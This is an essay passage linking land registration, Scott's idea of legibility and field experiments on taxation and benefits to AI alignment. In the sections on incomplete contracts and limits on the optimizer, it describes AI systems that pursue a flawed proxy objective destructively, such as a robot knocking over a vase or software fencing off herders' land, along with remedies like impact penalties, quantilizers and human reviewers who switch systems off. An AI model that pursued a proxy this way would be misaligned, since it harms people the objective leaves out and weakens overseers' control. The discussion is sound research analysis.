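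AI systems go out of date too. Developers may check an automatic scorer against a fixed set of tasks that experts have judged, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that such a set can remain internally consistent even when it no longer reflects current work. Faster data entry solves only part of the problem. The Bangladeshi system cuts the time needed for each page by about two-thirds, but the obstacle in East Kadianga was that families saw no reason to report an inheritance. Machines can keep a record current without anyone's report when a change leaves a visible trace, such as a new house, but not when a father divides his farm by word of mouth.

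A study of food benefits illustrates the problem of missing correction. From October 2027, American states with payment errors of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food program. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a language model that reads each case file and flags discrepancies for staff. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with the model's flags. The combined method would be a large benefit, including for families who would otherwise receive too little.

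But the simulation assumes that the model catches 80 percent of the errors visible in a file and none of the others, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. The study assumes this limit rather than testing it, though it is hard to see how a model that only reads files could avoid it. Chohlas-Wood knows about the invisible errors only because state auditors re-interview a random sample of recipients. The auditors draw that sample from households already receiving benefits, so a family that the state wrongly refused appears in neither the data nor the error rate. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program to avoid the new charges. Either step could improve a state's finances while removing the families who lost food aid from its statistics.

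### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied omission for decades as the problem of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify what a worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that nobody can write one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. People who design objectives for AI face similar limits, so the paper treats a flawed objective as normal rather than as a mistake that more care would have prevented.

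In its main example, a worker has a contract that pays by the box for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. The worker knows that law and custom add *implied terms* to the contract. Breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

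The herders' path across parcel 417 is like the vase, in that only an implied term can protect it. Kenya's judges spent decades arguing over whether a register entry has implied terms. In effect, Kneller J held in *Esiroyo* that it does not, and the Supreme Court later held in *Kiebia* that it does. Implied terms also need someone who can enforce them. An owner who lives in the village and ploughs up the path will have to face the herders at the next harvest, but a buyer from the capital or a computer program will not. Registration made it safe for strangers to buy land, which weakened implied terms long before anyone proposed automating it.

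Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on research about jobs that are only partly measurable. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though the scores are easy to collect. Similarly, it may help to reward an AI system less strongly, or not at all, for the measurable part of a task when another important part has no measure. Cambodia's target of a million titles rewarded issuing titles but gave no credit for settling disputes.

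Parties often leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate it when they know more, and the paper suggests that designers might plan to revise an AI's objective in the same way. This analogy is weaker for land registration. The person who hired the box carrier will notice the broken vase and complain. But the herders were never parties to the agency's objective and may not know that it exists, so renegotiation helps them only if someone includes them.

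### Why AI might do better than a register

The paper proposed building AI systems that can consult the norms around them, as the box carrier does, which was still a research agenda in 2018. Language models have since learned from a great deal of writing about how people live. A model might well check whether herders use the stubble before it recommends a fence, even if the register has no column for this. That would distinguish it from the traffic, pandemic and insulin systems, which had only numbers to work with.

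A government also need not make the register the objective. A ministry could give an AI system the register as one document among many and ask where a new canal would do the least damage. If the register omits a right, other information can then fill the gap. But more information does not fix an objective that omits the right. A system that had records of every herder would still reduce grazing to zero if its score counted only grain.

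In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for widening the range of information institutions can use. They accept Scott's account of why states standardize. Officials could not process a different description from every village, so they settled for *thin* descriptions, mostly numbers in fixed categories. Anthropologists write *thick* descriptions, which explain what an action means to the people involved, but no government could employ enough anthropologists to describe every village. They argue that language models remove this limit because they can write and compare thick descriptions in large numbers. A land office could keep the household's own account of parcel 417, including who farms what and in which season, and a model could consult thousands of similar accounts when planning a canal.

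This proposal has not been tried on land, but narrower results suggest that parts of it are feasible. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) reports that the best single model located old grants from their written boundary descriptions with an average error of 23 kilometres, a third of the error of the professional mapping method it was compared with. That is accurate enough to be useful to a historian, but not to settle a boundary. *AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (2025) describes a model that searched property deeds in Santa Clara County, California, for clauses that had barred people from homes because of their race. Keyword searches had a false positive rate of 28.9 percent, and the model reduced it to zero. Lawyers still reviewed every clause before the county removed it.

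A system could also question people directly. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents a test in which an agent interviews someone to work out which public benefits they qualify for. An interview can bring out a fact that is in no file, which the food-benefit simulation could not do. But the agent's goal in the test is to decide in as few turns as possible, and a tenant with a complicated arrangement may need many turns to explain it.

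Human officials have a poor record as well. Scott favors local knowledge, but in Kenya and Cambodia some of the people with discretion over land took it for themselves or used it to reward supporters. An AI system that treated every claimant alike would not have done this. The evidence that officials abused their discretion is solid, but there is much less evidence that an AI system would have done better, since the same politicians might have chosen its rules. At Boeung Kak, the authorities decided to exclude the lake, and an impartial clerk, human or artificial, would have carried out that decision.

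AI might also expose officials to closer inspection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) uses the word *scrutability* to mean how well outsiders can understand the state, roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility. American agencies have become harder to follow as their work has grown more technical and their procedures have multiplied. Changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. Caputo argues that courts and citizens could use AI to question such records at little cost, and that agencies should document how they test and update their own systems. A tool that compared each year's register with the last would have helped the farmers of Chatterjeepuram, who discovered a change in their records only because they had kept an old printout. They would still have needed access to the log, which officials kept to themselves.

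### Files and slack

An official who relies on a herder's story must be able to defend the decision later. Administrative law, as Caputo describes it, works largely through records and stated reasons, and courts often review whether the record adequately supports a decision, not whether the decision was correct. An AI model may draw on many sources, but the official can use what it learns only if it is in the record in a form that a judge will accept. If the statute gives effect only to registered interests, even detailed testimony about the unregistered path across parcel 417 will not change the decision.

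That reply is strong against a narrow statute but weaker elsewhere. Files can contain testimony, and Rwanda's registration teams accepted witnesses when claimants had no papers. Conflicting testimony is a harder problem. Kommers and colleagues list preserving several interpretations among the open challenges for their proposal, along with changes in meaning over time. Suppose the wife says the strip of beans is hers for life, while her brother-in-law says it returns to the family when her husband dies. A model can store both accounts indefinitely, but an official who must pay compensation for the strip has to choose between them or divide the money, and that choice becomes the record.

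Gathering testimony more widely can also leave out many of the same people. If the land office takes testimony by phone, it will hear from people who have one. *AllotNet* (2026) reports that 53 percent of women in Togo own a phone, compared with 79 percent of men. A register built from these calls would contain far more detail than parcel 417's single row but could still underrepresent widows.

The other reply concerns *slack*, the gap between what the rules require and what gets enforced. Russian villagers kept farming strips that they had consolidated only on paper, and Kenyan sons farmed land still registered to their dead fathers. These unrecorded arrangements survived partly because the state was slow. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) compares machine learning with Scott's account of land tenure and argues that systems that act quickly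 and at scale can leave the people subject to them no way to opt out.

There is good historical evidence that slack protected people. The claim that AI would remove it is a forecast, though simpler software in India gives it some support. Jharkhand's fingerprint checks reduced the food that reached households with no linked identity number, and Dharani blocked sales that a local official could have allowed. The law may restore some of the slack. *AllotNet* notes that from 2 December 2027, European rules will treat AI that judges eligibility for essential public assistance as high-risk, and that the requirements include human oversight. But an overseer who has a thousand cases a day and can read only the file will not restore much of it.

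Slack in enforcement protected dishonest arrangements too. The guardian who registered his dead brother's land as his own also depended on nobody checking, and a system that compared the register with the family's account might have caught him before he sold. Faster enforcement would help his nephews but hurt the herders on parcel 417, unless the system could tell an unrecorded right from an unrecorded theft, which it could not do from the register alone.

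## Attempts to keep unrecorded rights in view

An agency that suspects its register is incomplete can try to learn more about the land, or it can limit what it does until it knows more. Governments and researchers have tried both, though usually on easier questions than who may graze animals on a particular parcel after harvest.

### Records with room for more claims

The Social Tenure Domain Model is a land record designed for claims that an ordinary register can't hold. The Global Land Tool Network, which UN-Habitat hosts, developed it with surveyors and Dutch researchers, and the 2012 international standard for land administration data includes it. It links a party, a piece of ground and the relationship between them, instead of using an owner column. The party can be a person, a couple or a clan. The relationship can be ownership, tenancy, grazing or an occupation that the law does not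 recognize, and the model can record several relationships for the same ground even if they conflict.

This schema could record all five claims to parcel 417. The brother's corner would be a small polygon inside the field, and the herders' path would be a line across it. The standard also lets a right recur at set times, so the grazing right could be recorded as starting each year after the harvest.

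Members of a slum dwellers' federation in Mbale, Uganda, began using the model's free software in 2011 to list households in informal settlements, which gave them figures to take to the municipality. Published accounts of such projects come largely from organizations that promote the model, and they describe what people recorded better than what the records later prevented. An entry has only the force a state or a chief agrees to give it, and a list of unauthorized occupants could also help an agency evict them. Someone must also fill in the extra fields, and Kenyan officials hardly ever did.

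Ethiopia made a smaller change to its form. Certificates in the Amhara and Southern regions carried both spouses' names and photographs, whereas Tigray, which started earlier, had issued them to household heads. Deininger, Ali and colleagues (2008), in *Rural Land Certification in Ethiopia*, put the cost of certification at about a dollar a parcel. Melesse, Dabissa and Bulte (2018), in *Joint Land Certification Programmes and Women's Empowerment*, compared similar households with and without joint certificates and found that wives who held one had more say in household decisions. Certificates were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may have existed beforehand.

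When a land certificate has room for only two names, someone has to decide which wife in a polygamous household is listed with the husband. Ethiopia's ban on selling farmland protects a wife whether or not her name is on the certificate, but it also stops the couple from selling when they want to leave.

Community titles do not list individual rights. Under Mozambique's 1997 land law, a community can have its outer boundary mapped, a process called *delimitation*, while local rules continue to govern the land inside. The law recognizes customary occupation even if nobody has registered it, so delimitation is evidence of a right that already exists. On the invented field, the herders' path would need no separate entry if the herders belonged to the community. If they came from elsewhere, the title could leave them worse off, as Boone warns about tenants.

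*Protecting Community Lands and Resources* (Knight et al., 2012) describes an experiment in Liberia, Mozambique and Uganda that used a lottery to give communities different amounts of legal help with documenting their land. Communities with trained local paralegals generally made the most progress. Agreeing on the outer boundary often revived old disputes with neighbours, so even a record showing only that boundary took a lot of negotiation.

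A community title can protect land from a ministry without protecting poorer members from the people who hold the title on the group's behalf. From 1968, Kenyan law let Maasai herders register *group ranches*, which elected committees managed for the members. The group titles kept outsiders away. But *Subdividing the Commons* (2007), by the political scientist Esther Mwangi, reports that when ranches in Kajiado district broke up into individual parcels, committee members and their wealthier allies tended to get larger ones.

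### Officials against a formula in Dakar

Scott's work suggests relying on people with local knowledge. Randomized trials in two African cities tested versions of this advice, which worked badly in one city and well in the other.

Dakar, Senegal's capital, taxes property on the rent it could earn each year. For the city's first digital property tax census, which ran mainly from 2021 to 2023, a lottery divided 94 neighbourhoods with 41,609 plots into two groups. In one group, temporary employees of the tax administration visited each property and judged its value, asking owners and tenants about rents if they could. In the other, they recorded 18 features visible from outside, such as the type of cladding, and a formula combined these with satellite measurements to estimate the property's value.

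Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, also tested a simpler formula that ignored everything the employees had entered and used only location, built area and number of floors. They compared all three methods with licensed assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. The "legal rate" in the table is the tax that would be due on the assessors' values.

| Result | Officials' judgement | Formula with officials' entries | Formula alone |
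|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation from the median tax rate | 143% | 60% | 46% |
| Median tax rate, cheapest fifth of properties (legal rate 4.4%) | 3.8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Median tax rate, most expensive fifth (legal rate 8.6%) | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Share of all tax due from the most valuable tenth | 49.9% | 63.3% | 66.9% |

The formula alone had an average error 56 percent lower than the officials' method. Under the officials' method, owners of expensive houses paid a lower rate than owners of cheap ones, and the bill depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between individual officials accounted for 34 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 percent when the formula used their entries.

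The evidence points to ignorance rather than bribery. In an exercise where nobody could gain from a wrong answer, the officials looked at a photograph of an expensive house and, on average, valued it at 31 percent of the assessors' figure. They also valued the same house about 31 percent lower when told its owner was retired. A sheet of facts about local property values did not make their estimates more accurate.

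The formula typically overvalued the cheapest properties, at 124 percent of the assessors' figure, while the officials undervalued them, at 83 percent. The formula was still closer to the assessors on average, because the officials' guesses varied so widely, but an owner with little money may care more about whether an error is too high or too low. In the cheapest fifth, 63 percent of owners preferred an official to a formula for their own bill. In the most expensive fifth, 58 percent preferred the formula, although it would raise their taxes the most.

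Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overcharging poor owners could send officials to assess the cheapest fifth of properties and use the formula for the rest. This would reduce the tax assessed per franc of cost from 798 francs to 463. It would also miss some poor owners, because the method for predicting which properties are in the cheapest fifth overlooks 17 percent of those properties.

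The study is strong evidence for using a formula to estimate rents, but much weaker evidence about land rights. The tax administration had excluded informal settlements from it. Licensed assessors provided a benchmark figure for every property in the comparison, but no assessor can supply a comparable figure for a widow's claim to land. The employees still had to ask residents who owned each property because the formula could not determine ownership.

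Officials have done better on other tasks. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2021), another Senegalese study, compared tax audits chosen by inspectors with audits chosen by a risk score. Both sets of audits found similar rates of evasion, but the inspectors chose larger firms, so their audits raised more money in fines. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that those inspectors were highly skilled, and that the risk score's designers had no data on true evasion for calibrating it. The designers of the Dakar formula could use 4,916 valuations by assessors.

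### Chiefs against tax collectors in Kananga

In 2018, the provincial government in Kananga, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, assigned the city's 356 neighbourhoods by lottery to different kinds of property tax collector. State agents went door to door in some neighbourhoods, while in others the collector was the city chief, a long-standing resident who helps settle property disputes and organizes communal labour. Both charged the same tax, about $2 or $9 a year depending on a house's building materials, and earned a share of what they deposited.

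Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2022), in *Local Elites as State Capacity*, found that chiefs raised the share of owners who paid by 3.2 percentage points and revenue by 44 percent. An earlier version of the study, by Balan, Bergeron and colleagues (2020), explains how. Chiefs made no more visits than the state agents, and they did no better on the first round, when every collector had to call at each house in order. They did better once they could choose which houses to revisit. In a quiz about randomly chosen property owners, chiefs scored 73 percent higher than the agents.

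In a third group of neighbourhoods, state agents spent half a day with the chief, who went through the property list line by line and said who was able and willing to pay. These agents collected about 32 percent more revenue than agents working alone. Much of what the chiefs knew could therefore be written down and passed on, but agents with this advice still collected less than the chiefs did. The chiefs may have known things that were hard to put on a list, such as when a family would have cash.

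Chiefs also took more bribes. The share of households reporting bribes or other informal payments was 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points higher where chiefs collected the tax, depending on the measure. A typical bribe was a third of the lower tax and was paid instead of it, so the treasury lost more than the household paid. But chiefs assessed houses more accurately and were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled people, as the law required.

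The additional taxpayers all lived in houses in the $2 category, so by the measure of house quality, chiefs shifted the tax burden towards poorer people. However, surveys did not find that these taxpayers had lower incomes or less cash than those who paid state agents. Balan and colleagues calculate that a government should prefer its own agents only if it considers a dollar of bribes at least 15 times as bad as a dollar of revenue is good.

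Local knowledge helps reconcile the two experiments. Dakar's employees did not know many of the houses they valued, and few had experience with expensive property, while Kananga's chiefs were judging neighbours they had known for years. An elder in the village around parcel 417 would know about the herders, but a temporary employee from the district office probably would not. Neither experiment tested whether the elder would mention them. The chiefs in Kananga used what they knew to collect more tax, and they earned more when they succeeded.

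### Telephoning the farmers

Telangana's Rythu Bandhu payment began in May 2018 with paper cheques, two years before the Dharani portal. The state owed 5.7 million farmers 4,000 rupees an acre and wanted to pay them before the monsoon, when farmers buy seed and fertilizer. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple way to make local officials deliver the cheques. In about a quarter of the state's 498 subdistricts, randomly chosen, officials learned that a call centre would phone at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether the money had arrived, and that the officials' superiors would see the answers.

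| Outcome | Other subdistricts | Change with phone monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers who received the money before the monsoon | 69% | +2.4 points |
| Farmers who ever received it | 83% | +1.3 points |

After the second change, 17,771 more farmers cashed a cheque, which reduced the number going without by 7.8 percent. The calls cost 3.6 cents for each extra dollar delivered. Among the quarter of farmers with the least land, the share who were paid rose by 2.2 percentage points. Only about 60 percent of farmers had a listed mobile number, but the study found no sign that officials favoured those with phones.

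The officials appear to have worked harder because they expected their superiors to check. The information in the reports came too late to help, since nearly 95 percent of the cheques that would ever be delivered had gone out before the reports arrived. Calling people therefore works quite differently from waiting for them to complain. Muralidharan and colleagues note that India's food ration system, which serves hundreds of millions of people, registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016.

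However, the calls missed the same people that a survey drawn from a register would miss. Only registered landholders were due money, so nobody would have called a tenant or an owner whose name had dropped out of the record. Calling everyone in a village to ask who uses each field would take longer than asking about a cheque, and the answers would be harder to verify. In Telangana, researchers could check farmers' answers against bank records, and the two agreed 88.6 percent of the time.

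### Limits on the optimizer

More information does little to protect rights that nobody thinks to ask about. Another approach is to limit how far a system may pursue its objective.

The oldest such restriction is a legal floor, which protects an unrecorded use regardless of what is in the register, as in the earlier worked example. Kenya's customary trusts show that such protection can work in practice, but a family may need a lawyer and many years to benefit from it.

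A designer could also tell the system to leave everything outside its objective unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. Starting from (6, 6) in the worked example, with unrecorded uses held at 6, the system would raise recorded uses to 8 and stop. The total value would be 14, just below the maximum of 14.14. This is difficult because the system has to avoid disturbing things its designers never listed.

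Researchers usually approximate this with an *impact penalty*, which lowers the system's score when it changes the world too much. The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues used a related penalty for unusual situations, with good results. Developers of language models also commonly penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour during training, though this limits changes in the model's answers, not changes to land. A general penalty on change would also discourage a canal that everyone wanted and protect the guardian who had already registered his nephews' land as his own.

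Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a case in which a person sees the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. Each new proxy should contain the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use.

Suppose the land in the worked example starts at (4, 8), worth 12. Recorded uses are scarcer and bring more value for the resources they use, so the reviewer tells the system to increase them. Because some resources are idle, recorded uses can rise to 6 without reducing unrecorded ones. After that, unrecorded uses fall, but the total keeps rising until both equal 7.07. A reviewer who stops the system there gets the highest possible value, 14.14. Without a reviewer, a system with the same proxy would continue to (10, 0), worth 10.

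The guarantee requires, among other things, that the system not waste resources, so that it reduces an unrecorded use only when this helps a recorded one. If it could destroy things for no benefit, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. An agency that reviews its software once a year would act too late if the software could finance a thousand fences in a month.

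The hardest condition to meet in land registration is that the reviewer must see unrecorded uses. Updating a proxy every week does not help the herders if the weekly report comes from the register, which omits their use of the land. The result is purely mathematical, although retraining a language model's scorer on fresh human judgments roughly resembles it in practice.

A *quantilizer* limits the search itself by picking at random from the top-scoring share of options, such as the best tenth, instead of always taking the option with the highest score. Cross and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. They argue that their results on catastrophic proxies favour designs like this over relying on training alone to make a system safe.

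Suppose an irrigation office's ordinary practice could produce 1,000 equally likely plans, and one that would ruin the stream gets the top score because of an error in the data. A system that maximizes the score will always choose that plan, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 will choose it once in a hundred times. In general, picking at random from the top share *q* makes any plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was under ordinary practice, so expected harm can grow by no more than that factor.

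This works less well for the herders. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 plans fence off their stubble. Fencing raises recorded output, so all 50 could be among the top 100. The quantilizer would then choose a fence half the time, compared with 5 percent under ordinary practice. The method relies on ordinary practice being mostly safe, which is doubtful in a district where officials have always overlooked herders. It also loses some of the benefit when the best-scoring plan really is the best.

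A similar limit applies when a language model writes *n* answers and submits the one with the highest score, since this makes any particular answer at most *n* times as likely. Khalaf and colleagues found that quality can still eventually decline despite this limit.

### The legibility trap

Most of these remedies depend on consulting the people affected. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that institutions can absorb consultation into paperwork without letting it change anything. They call this the *legibility trap*, borrowing "legibility" from Scott. Their evidence is 22 documents about three American programs: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, facial recognition in Detroit and a surveillance law in Oakland.

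Allegheny County's own account cites six project meetings as evidence of community engagement. According to the process evaluation, the outside participants were people such as caseworkers, service providers and a judge. None of the documents lists families scored by the tool as participants or records their objection that it treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. In Detroit, a resident told the city council that the police were using a racially biased technology on Black people while mostly white cities were banning it. The council treated her objection as a preference to weigh against public safety and renewed the contract.

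Pandey and Saxena expect the trap wherever an institution answers only for what it has documented, it sets the categories for its records before anyone speaks, and the most serious objections do not fit those categories. Better minutes would therefore not help, because a land office could record that it had consulted the herders about the second crop on parcel 417, and list their preferred dates for moving cattle, but have nowhere to record that they did not want the fence at all.

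Oakland is a partial exception. Before its council approves surveillance technology, it must consider the advice of an independent privacy commission and find that the benefits outweigh the costs. The city must also justify the purchase and report every year on how the technology is used. Residents won these protections by organizing, rather than through a better workshop. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission requested.

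The three cases cannot show how common the trap is, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different versions of it. Official documents are also better evidence of what an institution recorded than of what changed officials' minds. Staff judgement can matter even when the public has little influence. In Allegheny, according to research the paper cites, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent disparity in the rate of cases selected for investigation between Black and white children, and staff reduced it to 9 percent.

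Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a single case in which a well-designed consultation gave a community real control over a public AI system already in use, without any outside legal authority behind it. They found none in the literature they reviewed. People could disagree, however, about what counts as real control. The Telangana calls would not qualify, because farmers only answered questions and the pressure on officials came from their superiors. For parcel 417, a counterexample would be a case where the herders objected to a fence that the software had recommended and their objection alone stopped it, in a district where no law required anyone to listen.
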